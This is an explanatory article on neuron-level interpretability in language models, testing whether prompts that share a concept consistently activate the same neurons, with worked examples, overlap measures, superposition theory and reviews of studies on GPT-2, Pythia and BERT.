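# Do prompts that share a concept activate the same neurons in language models?

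## What the assumption says and how it can be tested

Many methods for finding where a language model represents a concept assume that prompts sharing the concept consistently produce high activations in the same neurons. For example, the prompts "It rained all night", "Bring an umbrella, it's pouring" and "The drizzle stopped around noon" are worded differently but all concern rain. If the assumption holds, some neurons have high activations on all three, and a researcher who finds those neurons has found where the model represents rain.

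A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Its builders choose the training procedure but not what the network learns from it, so researchers have to look inside to find out. They usually look for concepts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept as a unit of information that stays recognisable from one context to the next, such as a dog, the colour red or words of praise. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) includes concepts ranging from words that start with "anti-" to the names of capital cities.

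Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) state the assumption explicitly in *FADE*, where they test verbal descriptions of neurons and similar units. One of their premises is that a unit that encodes a concept activates much more strongly on texts that express the concept. They call this a strong assumption because it also implies that the unit should activate strongly only for that concept, and they acknowledge that it will not always hold.

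### From a prompt to an activation

A model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers. Each token position then has its own running vector, called the residual stream. In a transformer, the design behind today's main language models, each layer adds to this vector twice. Attention first adds information from other positions, so the vector at "pouring" can include information from "umbrella". The MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron) then processes each position separately and adds the result. The residual stream at any depth is therefore the token's starting vector plus everything the layers so far have added.

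Neurons are the units in the hidden layer of the MLP block. Write $x$ for the residual stream at one position, after a rescaling step. In a plain MLP, neuron $i$ multiplies $x$ by its own weight vector, adds a constant and applies a nonlinear function:

$$a_i = \sigma(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

The classic choice for $\sigma$ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The result $a_i$ is the neuron's activation at that token. The block then multiplies each neuron's output vector by that neuron's activation and adds the results to the residual stream.

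Many current models use a gated MLP instead. Shazeer proposed the most common variant, SwiGLU, in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020), and *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models that use it. Here each neuron has two input vectors, and its activation is a product:

$$a_i = \text{Swish}(w_{\text{gate},i} \cdot x)\,(w_{\text{in},i} \cdot x), \qquad \text{Swish}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

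Because a gated neuron's activation is a product, it can be a large negative number as well as a large positive one when the neuron responds strongly, as Gerstner and Schütze (2025) point out in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*. This makes "high" activation ambiguous. The sign is a matter of convention, since reversing the signs of both $w_{\text{in}}$ and the output vector leaves the neuron's contribution unchanged. A search for only large positive values will therefore miss the strong negative responses.

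A neuron outputs one number, its activation, for each token. OpenCoder-1.5B, a small model for program code, has 24 layers of 6,144 neurons each, or 147,456 neurons, so a ten-token prompt produces about 1.5 million activations. Any statement about "the neurons for rain" reduces a table of that size to a short list of neurons.

### Four claims in one

The assumption bundles four claims, and each needs a test of its own:

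1. Consistency: a neuron responds whenever the prompt contains the concept.
2. Specificity: it responds little when the concept is absent.
3. Stable set: the responding neurons form the same group each time.
4. Effect: changing these neurons changes what the model outputs about the concept.

Consistency is easy to achieve without specificity, because a neuron that fires on every text also fires on every text about rain. Puri and colleagues give a milder example, a unit that reacts strongly to the word "each" but also to many unrelated words.

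The opposite case is a neuron that is specific and unreliable. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, imagine one with the label "the years 2000 and 2001" that fires only on "2000". It never fires outside its concept, and it misses half of it. Their actual data are messier. They took 300 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model, whose automatic descriptions had scored best in earlier work, and asked whether each neuron fired on all and only the strings that its description covers. On average 64% of the covered strings made the neuron fire, and only 50% of the strings that made it fire fell under the description. One neuron with the label "days of the week" fired for Wednesday, missed Thursday, and fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. (Huang and colleagues call the 64% precision and the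 50% recall, because they grade the description as a predictor of the neuron. Grading the neuron as a detector of the concept swaps the two names.)

The claim that a concept has a stable set of neurons is about the set as a whole rather than individual neurons. It has two versions that are easy to confuse. One is about whether the same neurons are active on each prompt, and the other is about whether a method selects the same neurons from each batch of prompts. A neuron that fires strongly on only 60% of prompts about rain may still be selected from every batch, so the selections can match even when the active neurons vary between prompts.

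Lists of neurons can also change even when the neurons on them do what they were selected to do. This happened in research on hallucinations, the false answers that models present as fact. *H-Neurons* (2025) measures how much each neuron contributes while a model answers trivia questions, fits a classifier to separate true answers from false ones, and keeps the neurons with positive weights. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) tested this procedure on several models and question sets. The selected neurons predicted false answers, and suppressing them shifted accuracy more than suppressing random neurons did. But the selection was not unique, because the classifier favours short lists and keeps only a few neurons from a cluster that rises and falls together. No neuron was selected on all three question sets.

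Observation alone cannot show that a neuron affects the output, because an activation may contain information that the model does not use. Huang and colleagues tested for an effect with prompts such as "The year after 2023 is". They replaced one neuron's value with its value on a different year and checked whether the answer changed to match. They found no evidence that the concepts in the neurons' descriptions influenced the output through those neurons. An effect also does not show that a neuron is specific to one concept. *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (2026) steers a nine-billion-parameter model towards a concept by changing 256 of its units, which the paper calls neurons. Of those units, 81 recur in more than 80% of the interventions, although the concepts range from points of grammar to descriptions of meaning.

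### The rain prompts worked through

Suppose a model has five neurons, and a neuron counts as active when its activation passes some threshold. The last prompt is a control that lacks the concept.

| Prompt | Active neurons |
|---|---|
| It rained all night | 1, 2, 5 |
| Bring an umbrella, it's pouring | 1, 3, 5 |
| The drizzle stopped around noon | 1, 2, 5 |
| Simmer the onions for ten minutes (control) | 4, 5 |

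The usual measure of overlap between two sets is the Jaccard similarity, the size of their intersection divided by the size of their union:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The first two prompts together activate four neurons and share two of them, 1 and 5, so their overlap is 2/4 = 0.5. The first and third prompts activate identical sets, so their overlap is 1, and the second and third also have an overlap of 0.5. All three rain prompts activate neurons 1 and 5. The recipe prompt, which is the control, also activates neuron 5, so removing the control's neurons leaves only neuron 1.

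Neuron 5 is perfectly consistent but provides no information about rain. Neuron 1 remains a candidate, but one recipe is a weak control. The neuron might respond to weather in general, and checking that would require a prompt about snow. The comparison also doesn't show whether neuron 1 affects the model's output. Testing that would require ablating the neuron, which means replacing its activation with zero or with its average, and seeing whether the model gets worse at continuing sentences about rain.

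Researchers seldom take strict intersections because a single miss excludes a neuron. Neuron 2 is excluded because it responds to only two of the three rain prompts, and with more prompts nearly every neuron is excluded. Even a neuron that responds to 99% of rain prompts has only about a 5% chance of responding to 300 in a row, if its misses are independent. Most studies therefore average over prompts or rank the neurons.

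### Measures of overlap and response

A Jaccard value is hard to interpret without knowing the value expected by chance. Two random sets of three neurons out of five have an average Jaccard similarity of 0.46, because they must share at least one neuron. The 0.5 between the first two rain prompts is only slightly higher. In general, if two random sets each hold a fraction $p$ of a large number of neurons, their expected Jaccard similarity is about $p/(2-p)$.

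Overlap scores from different papers can have different chance levels. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, count a neuron as active when the size of its activation exceeds the median for that sentence. Half the neurons are therefore active on every sentence, and two random sets have a Jaccard similarity of about 0.33. Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, selects the top 5% of neurons and divides the intersection by the size of one set. Chance is 0.05 on that scale, or about 0.026 as a Jaccard similarity. An overlap of 0.5 on Wilam's scale is at least ten times chance, but it corresponds to a Jaccard similarity of 0.33, which is the chance level under the median rule.

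The formula for random sets sometimes underestimates how much two selections would overlap by chance. Mixture-of-experts models split each MLP block into many small blocks, called experts, and send each token through a few of them. In six such models, *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) selected the top 1% of neurons for a subject domain and found 53 to 84% of them in a tenth of the experts. Two selections for the same domain will share neurons merely because they draw on the same experts. The paper's baseline therefore picks neurons at random within each expert, keeping the number from each expert fixed. The two selections still overlapped more than this stricter baseline.

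Cosine similarity needs no threshold. It compares two full lists of activations, $a$ and $b$, by the angle between them:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity equals 1 when the two lists of neuron values are proportional and 0 when they are at right angles. A few neurons with very large values can dominate it, and if those neurons are always on, any two prompts will look alike.

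The next two measures score one neuron at a time. Average precision treats the neuron as a detector. Sort all prompts by activation, highest first, and go down the list. Each time a prompt with the concept turns up, note the precision, which is the share of prompts so far that contain the concept. Average precision is the mean of those shares, or in symbols

$$AP = \sum_j (r_j - r_{j-1})\,p_j$$

where $p_j$ is the precision at step $j$ and $r_j$ is the recall, the share of all concept prompts found by then. Say neuron 5 outputs 2.0, 1.8 and 1.7 on the rain prompts and 1.9 on the recipe. The order is rain, recipe, rain, rain, the precisions are 1, 2/3 and 3/4, and the average is 0.81. That sounds respectable, but shuffling the four prompts at random would give 0.84 on average.

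Real datasets have a less lopsided mix of sentences with and without the concept. In *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2025) score every neuron on 400 sentences that contain a concept and 1,000 sentences about other concepts. They call a neuron an expert when its average precision passes a threshold between 0.5 and 0.9. A random ordering of these sentences would score about 0.29, so a neuron that just passes the 0.5 threshold is well above chance but still detects the concept poorly.

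Cohen's d measures how far apart two groups of activations lie, in units of their spread:

$$d = \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_2}{s}$$

Here $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the two averages and $s$ is the pooled standard deviation within the groups. A neuron that averages 2.0 on rain prompts and 0.5 on others, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both, has a d of 3. Ait Hou and Hwa measure specificity with d, comparing a neuron's activations on one word with those on other words. They measure consistency by subtracting the ratio of the standard deviation to the mean from one. A neuron with the same activation on all text would get a perfect 1 for consistency, so they multiply the two scores before ranking neurons.

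### High compared with what, and at which token

Feldhus and Kopf say that a neuron has fired when its activation is above zero. That threshold is natural for ReLU, where all other activations are exactly zero. In a gated MLP, zero only separates positive activations from negative ones, so a different threshold is needed.

A fixed cutoff does not work for all neurons because their usual activations differ too much. Wilam describes some neurons that are ordinarily near 0 and others near 3, some varying by tenths and some by tens, so a rise of 0.5 can be large for one neuron and negligible for another. He therefore restates each activation as $z = (x - \mu_0)/\sigma_0$, where $x$ is now the neuron's activation and $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ are its own mean and spread on ordinary text. The choice of this baseline affects which neurons are selected. Wilam measured it separately for 20 kinds of token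 position in OpenCoder-1.5B, and when he merged those kinds into coarser ones, the selected neurons typically overlapped the original selection by only 0.73 to 0.87 on his scale.

Position matters because a neuron has a separate activation on each token of a prompt, and researchers must choose which to read. Ait Hou and Hwa read the last token of the target word, and Wilam reads the first. *H-Neurons* uses the tokens of the answer. Huang and colleagues take the largest value over all the tokens of a phrase, which gives a longer phrase more chances to count as a hit. Two studies of the same concept in the same model can therefore identify different neurons without either being wrong.

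Even the same word can be represented by different tokens. In Python code, the keyword "for" has a space before it when its line is indented and none otherwise. OpenCoder-1.5B has a separate token for each form, and Wilam found their starting vectors as unrelated as those of a random pair, with a cosine of 0.056. If a researcher's prompts mix the two forms, some of the inconsistency they find was already present in the starting vectors, before the first layer.

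Each study's choice of controls determines what it counts as the absence of a concept. Wilam compares loops with prompts in which "for" appears inside a string, a comment or a name, to remove the effect of the token itself. Fedzechkina and colleagues use sentences about other concepts as controls. Puri and colleagues sample ordinary text, have a language model rate how clearly each sample expresses the concept, and discard the samples that express it partially. Because those samples are excluded, the scores overstate how sharply the original texts divide into those that express the concept and those that don't.

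### Words with several meanings, neurons with several concepts

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated concepts, such as rain and tax law. Barez and colleagues also require that changing the neuron's activation influences the model's behaviour on both concepts. A common explanation for such neurons is superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has neurons. Polysemantic neurons are different from polysemous words, such as "bank", which can mean a lender or the side of a river.

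The two phenomena can look identical in the data. A neuron that fires for "bank" both as a lender and as a riverside has responded to two unrelated concepts, so it would usually be counted as polysemantic. Ait Hou and Hwa object that the neuron may simply respond to the written word "bank", in which case it detects only one thing and there is nothing for superposition to explain. The rain prompts partly avoid this problem because "rained", "pouring" and "drizzle" are different words. If all three prompts contained the word "rain", we could not tell whether a neuron was responding to the concept or to the written word.

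### Who relies on the assumption

Different users depend on different claims. People who locate concept neurons most need the set of neurons to be stable, because otherwise their list applies only to the prompts they tested. The best-known example is the search for knowledge neurons, which Wilam describes as the neurons with the largest attribution score for a fact. People who edit facts need the effect to carry over to every wording of the fact, and they need specificity so that the edit doesn't change other facts.

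Steering, which pushes a model's output towards or away from a concept, often relies on a looser form of the assumption. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) describes the common method of averaging the model's internal vectors over prompts with the concept, subtracting the average over prompts without it, and adding a multiple of the difference while the model writes. This requires a shared direction rather than shared neurons. Averaging can also hide a good deal of inconsistency, since a clear difference may come from only half the prompts.

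Monitoring requires the least evidence about cause, because a monitor works whether or not the activations it reads drive the output. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how researchers used probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, as safety monitors to flag high-stakes conversations or deceptive intent. Such a monitor does need consistency across wordings not seen in training, because each lapse is a missed case, and specificity, because each stray response is a false alarm.

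## What theory predicts about a concept's neurons

Theory gives little reason to expect every prompt about rain to strongly activate the same neurons. A neuron's activation depends on everything in the residual stream at its token position, and the concept is only part of that. How much the rest matters depends on how the model arranges its features, and researchers have not settled how trained language models do this.

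### The concept is one term in a sum

Most of the theory starts from the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model represents each feature as a direction in activation space. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, write a model's activations as a sum in which each active feature adds its own direction, multiplied by its strength. For the residual stream $x$ at one token, this gives

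$$x = \sum_j s_j v_j$$

where $v_j$ is the direction of feature $j$ and $s_j$ is its strength, which is zero for most features at most tokens. A neuron with weight vector $w$ then receives the input

$$w \cdot x = \sum_j s_j \,(w \cdot v_j)$$

The number $w \cdot v_j$ is the neuron's alignment with feature $j$. Training fixes the alignments, so only the strengths vary from prompt to prompt. If a neuron's alignment with rain is 0.8 and rain's strength is 3, rain contributes 2.4 to the neuron's input. Every other active feature also contributes a positive or negative amount.

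| Prompt | Input from rain | Input from other features | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain, first context | 2.4 | 0.6 | 3.0 |
| Rain, second context | 2.4 | −2.0 | 0.4 |
| No rain | 0 | 1.5 + 1.2 | 2.7 |

This neuron has a ReLU and no bias, so its activation equals its input whenever the input is positive. With a cutoff of 2, it detects rain in the first context, misses it in the second, and fires on a prompt unrelated to rain. No other cutoff separates the rain prompts from the unrelated one, because any cutoff below 0.4 is also below 2.7. Adding a bias would not help, since it would shift all three inputs by the same amount.

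Gated MLPs make the dependence on context stronger, because both of a gated neuron's inputs are sums of this kind. Suppose a concept is equally strong in two contexts and the gate input is 3.0 in both, which Swish turns into 2.86. If the second input is 0.5 in one context and −0.5 in the other, the neuron's activation is 1.43 in the first and −1.43 in the second.

The sum is an idealisation. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory, allows for a remainder that the features don't capture. It also notes that some concepts in language models take up several dimensions or lie along a curve. A neuron may align well with only part of a curve, which is one way it could fire for Wednesday but not for Thursday.

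### Why features share neurons

A neuron aligned only with rain would avoid the errors in the table. A model could have such a neuron for every feature if it had enough neurons. But Elhage and colleagues expect useful features to far outnumber neurons, since even a reference to a particular famous person could be a feature.

Superposition gets around the shortage because most features are sparse, meaning they are absent from most inputs. In the smallest example, which Shi and colleagues work through, a model stores two features in a single number, the first as +1 and the second as −1. A ReLU on each sign recovers whichever one is present. The scheme fails only when both features are present, because they cancel to zero, which is also the value when neither is present. If each feature independently occurs in 1% of inputs, that happens once in 10,000 inputs. A model that stored one feature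 and ignored the other would make an error once in 100.

This rare failure affects consistency because a concept stored this way is perfectly readable except in contexts that contain its partner, where it disappears.

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to see whether they would learn such arrangements. Each network compressed a list of artificial features into fewer dimensions and then reconstructed the list through a ReLU. With five features, two dimensions and no sparsity, the network represented the two most important features at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. A feature can therefore have its own dimension, share one, or go unrepresented, depending on how important and how sparse it is.

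These networks only store features, whereas the neurons of an MLP block also compute new ones. Shi and colleagues describe a construction by Hänni and colleagues that computes whether any given pair of features is present. Each neuron connects to a random selection of features with positive weights and has a bias of −1, so it fires when at least two of its features are present. To detect a particular pair, the readout averages all the neurons connected to both features. Each of these neurons fires every time the pair occurs, so it is perfectly consistent. It also fires for many other pairs, and only the average is specific to this one.

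Something similar happens in trained language models. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, looked for neurons that detect compound words in Pythia, a family of small open models. In the one-billion-parameter version, they found three neurons in one layer that fire on "social security" and mostly not on phrases with only one of the two words. All three also fire on many unrelated phrases, but the sum of their activations separates "social security" almost perfectly from everything else the researchers observed.

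Whether a network shares neurons among features can depend on how training penalises errors. Shi and colleagues report an experiment by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim in which a network with 50 neurons had to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features. When training penalised the square of each error, the network handled half the features and dropped the rest. When training penalised the fourth power, which puts much more weight on large errors, the network spread each feature over 5 to 7 neurons and used each neuron for 10 to 12 features.

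### How much interference to expect

When directions overlap, one active feature makes others look weakly active, which researchers call interference. The squared coordinates of a vector of length one add up to 1, so in $D$ dimensions they average $1/D$. The overlap between two random directions behaves like one of these coordinates, so its typical size is $1/\sqrt{D}$. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) reports that the residual stream of Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, has 4,096 dimensions. The typical overlap between random directions there would be 1/64, or about 0.016.

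The number of features a model can store has little effect on this figure. Elhage and colleagues note that the number of almost-perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) gives a formula in which interference grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of stored features, so storing 100 million features instead of one million raises interference by only about 15%.

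The number of features active at the same time matters much more. Their contributions have random signs and partly cancel, so $k$ of them add up to about $\sqrt{k}$ times the size of one. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, give the total as being of order

$$\sqrt{k/D}$$

for a readout vector of length one. With 100 active features in 4,096 dimensions, that is 10/64, or 16% of the strength of a single feature. With 400 it is 31%.

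If the rain neuron's weight vector has length one and 100 other features are active, each with a strength of 3, interference typically adds or subtracts about 0.47. The 0.6 in the first context is ordinary, but the −2.0 in the second is more than four times the typical size. Random overlap would almost never cause that miss, or the 2.7 on the prompt without rain. Errors that large require the neuron's weights to align strongly with a few other features, as they do in a polysemantic neuron.

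Neurons can filter out the small contributions. A bias of −0.5 followed by a ReLU sets any input below 0.5 to zero, but it also subtracts 0.5 from every real signal. Normalisation, the rescaling step before the MLP block, can't filter them out because it scales signal and interference by the same factor, as *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) points out. But it does affect whether a concept passes a fixed cutoff. Four times as many active features of equal strength roughly double the length of the residual stream, so after rescaling the concept contributes only about half as much. In a prompt with many active features, the concept's contribution can therefore fall below the cutoff even if the other features cancel perfectly.

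Real feature directions are not random. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that a model can arrange correlated features so that interference reinforces the signal. If "umbrella" and "cloud" usually accompany rain, aligning a rain neuron with those features may be useful. The neuron would detect rain more reliably on typical prompts but would be less specific, because clouds without rain would also activate it. *Signal in the Noise*, by Gong, Lai and colleagues, found that semantically distant features can also interfere strongly, and that the same odd pairings recur across models. Averaging over many prompts would not necessarily remove such interference.

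### Why single neurons have some special status

If features can point in any direction, looking at single neurons may seem arbitrary, as it is for single coordinates of the residual stream. One could rotate that whole space and adjust the weights that read from it and write to it, and the model would behave exactly as before. Elhage and colleagues therefore say that the residual stream has no privileged basis, meaning no set of axes that the architecture singles out.

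MLP neurons do have a privileged basis, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. Take two neurons with inputs 1 and −1. A ReLU turns them into 1 and 0. Rotating the inputs by 45 degrees first gives 1.41 and 0, which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives 1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0. A feature with its own neuron can pass through the ReLU without affecting the others, which is some reason to expect training to line features up with neurons.

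Bird (2025) tested whether the activation function causes this alignment in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*. Bird trained small autoencoders, networks that compress images and reconstruct them, with activation functions that act along directions other than the neurons. After training, the internal vectors clustered around the new directions and showed no alignment with the neurons. This is good evidence that the activation function causes the alignment, though the networks were far simpler than a language model, and clustering doesn't show that each concept has its own neuron.

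There is also a practical reason to start with neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) recommends studying them as fully as possible before moving to learned features, because nobody yet knows what properties the true features have. It also suggests that gated MLPs may represent more features while keeping activations sparse.

### Polysemantic neurons without a shortage

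A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. Shi and colleagues give an example with two neurons and two features whose directions are perpendicular. If the directions lie at 45 degrees to the neurons' axes, both neurons respond to both features. The features don't overlap, and rotating the space would give each feature its own neuron.

Polysemantic neurons can also form by chance, even when there are enough neurons for every feature, as Lecomte and colleagues (2024) showed with theory and experiments in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*. A network starts training with random weights, so some neuron will respond slightly more than the others to a given feature. Sometimes the same neuron does this for two unrelated features. Training then strengthens its connections to both, and regularisation (such as a penalty that favours sparse activations) or noise in the activations can keep those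 connections in place.

Features often start on the same neuron by chance, even when there are more neurons than features. If 1,000 features are each assigned at random to one of 4,000 neurons, about 125 pairs of features will start on the same neuron. Training may separate some of these pairs, but sharing a neuron does little harm if the two features rarely occur together.

This kind of sharing seems to affect the four claims quite differently from heavy interference. A neuron assigned by chance to both rain and tax law can respond to rain every time, and the set of rain neurons can stay the same, so the sharing reduces only specificity. Shi and colleagues note that no one has measured how much each cause contributes to polysemantic neurons in a trained model, so we cannot infer from a count of such neurons how much superposition to expect.

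### How context reaches a neuron

Attention brings in features from other words, such as "umbrella" before "pouring", and these affect a neuron in two ways. They can contribute directly to its input, as in the table above, or they can help earlier layers disambiguate the word, which changes the strength of the concept's feature. The rain feature should be strong for "pouring" after "umbrella" and weak for "pouring" after "teapot". A drop in activation from the first prompt to the second would therefore be correct, but a researcher who had labelled both as rain would record it as inconsistency.

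In most models that generate text, only attention moves information between positions, and each position reads only from itself and earlier ones. Later words therefore cannot change activations at an earlier word, at any layer. Because "The bank raised its rates" and "The bank was covered in reeds" start with the same two words, every neuron has the same activation at "bank" in each sentence. A researcher who compared activations only at that word would find complete overlap between the two meanings, even if the model distinguishes them at later words. Models such as BERT, whose attention reads in both directions, don't have this restriction.

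Context can also be part of what a neuron detects. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron in Pythia that activates on the keyword "return" only when the code is written in Go. A simple sum can produce this behaviour. If the "return" feature and the Go feature each add 2 and the bias is −3, the neuron's activation is 1 when both features are present and 0 when either is missing. If a researcher is studying "return statements in any language", this neuron fails in nearly every language, although it reliably detects "return" in Go.

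### Three accounts and their predictions

The theory allows three accounts of a concept's neurons, and different accounts may hold for different concepts in the same model. In the dedicated-neuron account, a few neurons are aligned with the concept and almost nothing else. In the superposition account, many neurons together represent the concept while also serving other features. Barez and colleagues trace work on concepts distributed across many units back to Hinton in 1986. In the context-dependent account, neurons detect the concept together with its setting, so different settings activate different neurons.

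| Claim | Dedicated neurons | Superposition | Context-dependent neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | High in all contexts | Often partial, and lower when many features are active | High in one setting, low in others |
| Specificity | High | Low for one neuron, higher for the group | High for the concept in its setting |
| Stable set | The same few neurons on every prompt | Varies between prompts, but large batches give similar selections | Stable within a setting, different between settings |
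| Effect | Strong for this concept, slight for others | Small for one neuron; changing the group also disturbs other concepts | Mostly confined to the matching setting |

Under superposition, the stable-set claim can hold for averages over many prompts without holding for individual prompts. Suppose ten neurons each receive 2.4 from the concept, with random interference of about 0.47 and a cutoff of 2. If the interference follows a bell curve, each neuron fires on about 80% of the prompts that contain the concept. On average, two such prompts share 6.4 active neurons out of the 9.6 that at least one of them activates, an overlap of about 0.67. Averaging over 100 prompts shrinks the interference to a tenth of its size, so all ten neurons exceed the cutoff in practically every batch.

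On the context-dependent account, larger batches make the selected neurons more consistent only if the batches contain the same mix of settings. Two batches of Go code would yield the same neurons for "return", but a batch of Go and a batch of Python might not. The misses also help distinguish this account from random interference, which scatters them across prompts. A context-dependent neuron misses nearly all the prompts from some settings and few from others.

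If a concept is too broad, neurons dedicated to narrower concepts can seem to respond to it inconsistently. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of athletes, which a model might represent through separate neurons for different sports. No single neuron would then respond to all athletes, and a classifier would need several neurons to recognise them, as it would under superposition. To distinguish the two cases, they suggest checking which neurons fire together. If each athlete activates only one of the neurons, the concept is probably a union of narrower ones. If several neurons all fire for every athlete, superposition is the better explanation.

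Interventions are harder to interpret than the table implies. Ablating a dedicated neuron may change little if another neuron carries the same information, so a weak effect doesn't rule out the dedicated-neuron account. A strong effect on the concept supports that account only if the ablation has little effect on unrelated concepts.

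## Observing neurons over large collections of text

The most direct way to find out what a neuron responds to is to run the model over a large collection of text (a corpus) and record the neuron's activation at every token. A researcher then sorts the passages by activation, reads the top ten or twenty, and looks for something they share. If they are all about rain, the researcher labels the neuron "rain".

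This procedure finds the passages that most activate a given neuron, so it doesn't test the assumption that passages sharing a concept activate the same neuron. Suppose a corpus mentions rain 10,000 times and a neuron fires strongly on 50 of those mentions. Its top twenty passages may all be about rain, and the label "rain" will look right even though the neuron misses 99.5% of the mentions. The misses aren't in the list of top passages, so counting them requires a set of rain passages collected without looking at the neuron. Descriptions of SAE features have the same limitation.

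Top passages are also weak evidence of specificity, because they cover only the extreme end of a neuron's range. Gurnee and colleagues describe a neuron in the smallest Pythia model (70 million parameters) that fires on many unrelated phrases, including "prime factors". But in 16 of its top 20 passages from ten billion tokens of the model's training text, it fires inside German words that begin with "Schönhe". Someone who read only those 20 passages would conclude that the neuron detects just that German fragment.

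In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 write a description of every neuron in GPT-2 XL from the passages that activated it most. A language model then tried to predict the neuron's activations from the description alone, and the correlation between predicted and actual activations was the description's score. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), the score reached 0.8 for more than 1,000 neurons, but the descriptions failed to capture the behaviour of the vast majority. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, so 1,000 is about one in 300. Even a correlation of 0.8 leaves 36% of the variance unexplained, and the 300 neurons whose descriptions Huang and colleagues found unreliable had some of the highest scores. A low score may mean that the neuron has no describable concept or only that the description is poor.

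### One neuron, four collections of text

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, tested whether a neuron's top passages lead to the same interpretation in different corpora. They ran BERT, a model that Google released in 2018, on 624,712 sentences from four collections: questions from the website Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and novels. BERT adds a special marker to the start of each sentence, and they used the final layer's vector at that marker, a list of 768 numbers, as a summary of the sentence. Their "neurons" are the 768 coordinates of this vector, not MLP neurons.

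On the Quora questions, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and others, so the neuron seemed to stand for song titles. On the question-answering passages, its top sentences began with a date and reported an event, such as an incident in the Battle of Britain. In the novels, its top sentences described characters pulling an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. The three patterns were each clear but had nothing obvious in common.

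To see how general this was, two annotators read each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it contained top sentences or random ones. Some of the top sets came from random directions, which are sums of all 768 coordinates with random weights.

| Ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators saw a pattern | Annotators disagreed | Sentences that fit the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 6.8 |
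| Top for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 6.9 |
| Chosen at random | 29 | 14% | 38% | 5.1 |

The sentences that activate a neuron most strongly share a pattern far more often than random sentences do, but the sentences that score highest along a random direction in activation space share a pattern about as often. Across the four collections of text, neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns.

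The result may not carry over to MLP neurons. BERT's final vector is the end state of the residual stream, which has no privileged basis, so there is no theoretical reason to expect its coordinates to mean more than random directions. The sample was also small. With 25 sets, the 80% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 61% to 91%, so there could still be a real difference between neurons and random directions. In 2026, Shi and colleagues point out that the paper reports no intervals, but they repeat its warning that a convincing description does not show that a unit is any different from a random direction.

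Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to the way BERT arranges concepts, which they sort into three kinds. A global concept has a direction along which sentences about it become more common, from any starting point in the space. A dataset-level concept has such a direction only within the region where one dataset's sentences lie. Sentences about a local concept lie close together but don't become steadily more common in any direction.

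Local concepts can produce a pattern in any direction. The neighbours of the sentence furthest out in that direction lie nearly as far out and tend to resemble it, so the top ten look alike. Each collection also occupies its own region of the space, so the sentences at the edge differ between collections. A simple classifier could usually tell which collection a sentence came from. A few odd sentences also appear repeatedly. The most unusual 1% of Quora questions filled 48% of all the top-ten places, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 of the 768 neurons. Excluding these outliers did not remove the illusion.

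Some neurons have the same relationship to a token across different collections of text. For 915 common tokens, the researchers divided each collection into fifths by a neuron's value and checked whether the token became steadily more common, or steadily rarer, from one fifth to the next. In any one collection, 23% to 30% of neuron–token pairs showed such a trend, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. About 1.6% of pairs rose in all four collections or fell in all four. That figure would be about 0.06% if trends in the four collections were independent, so the shared trends are real. But they are rare, since a trend found in one collection had only about a 6% chance of holding in the same direction in all four.

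A dataset-level direction, much like a context-dependent neuron, can look perfectly reliable on prompts from one source and fail on prompts from another. If all the prompts about rain come from novels, some of the selected neurons will probably respond specifically to rain in novels.

### Starting from the concept

A researcher can avoid the blind spot by labelling the text first. Gurnee and colleagues did this with a method called sparse probing. They trained classifiers to predict each of more than 100 labelled features, such as the language of the text or the grammatical role of a word, from at most $k$ neurons in a layer. With $k = 1$, the classifier uses only the neuron that best separates text with the feature from text without it. They tested seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

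They graded each classifier on held-out text with the F1 score, which combines its precision $P$ and its recall $R$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

For a classifier with a single neuron, recall measures consistency and precision measures specificity, so a high F1 score is evidence for both.

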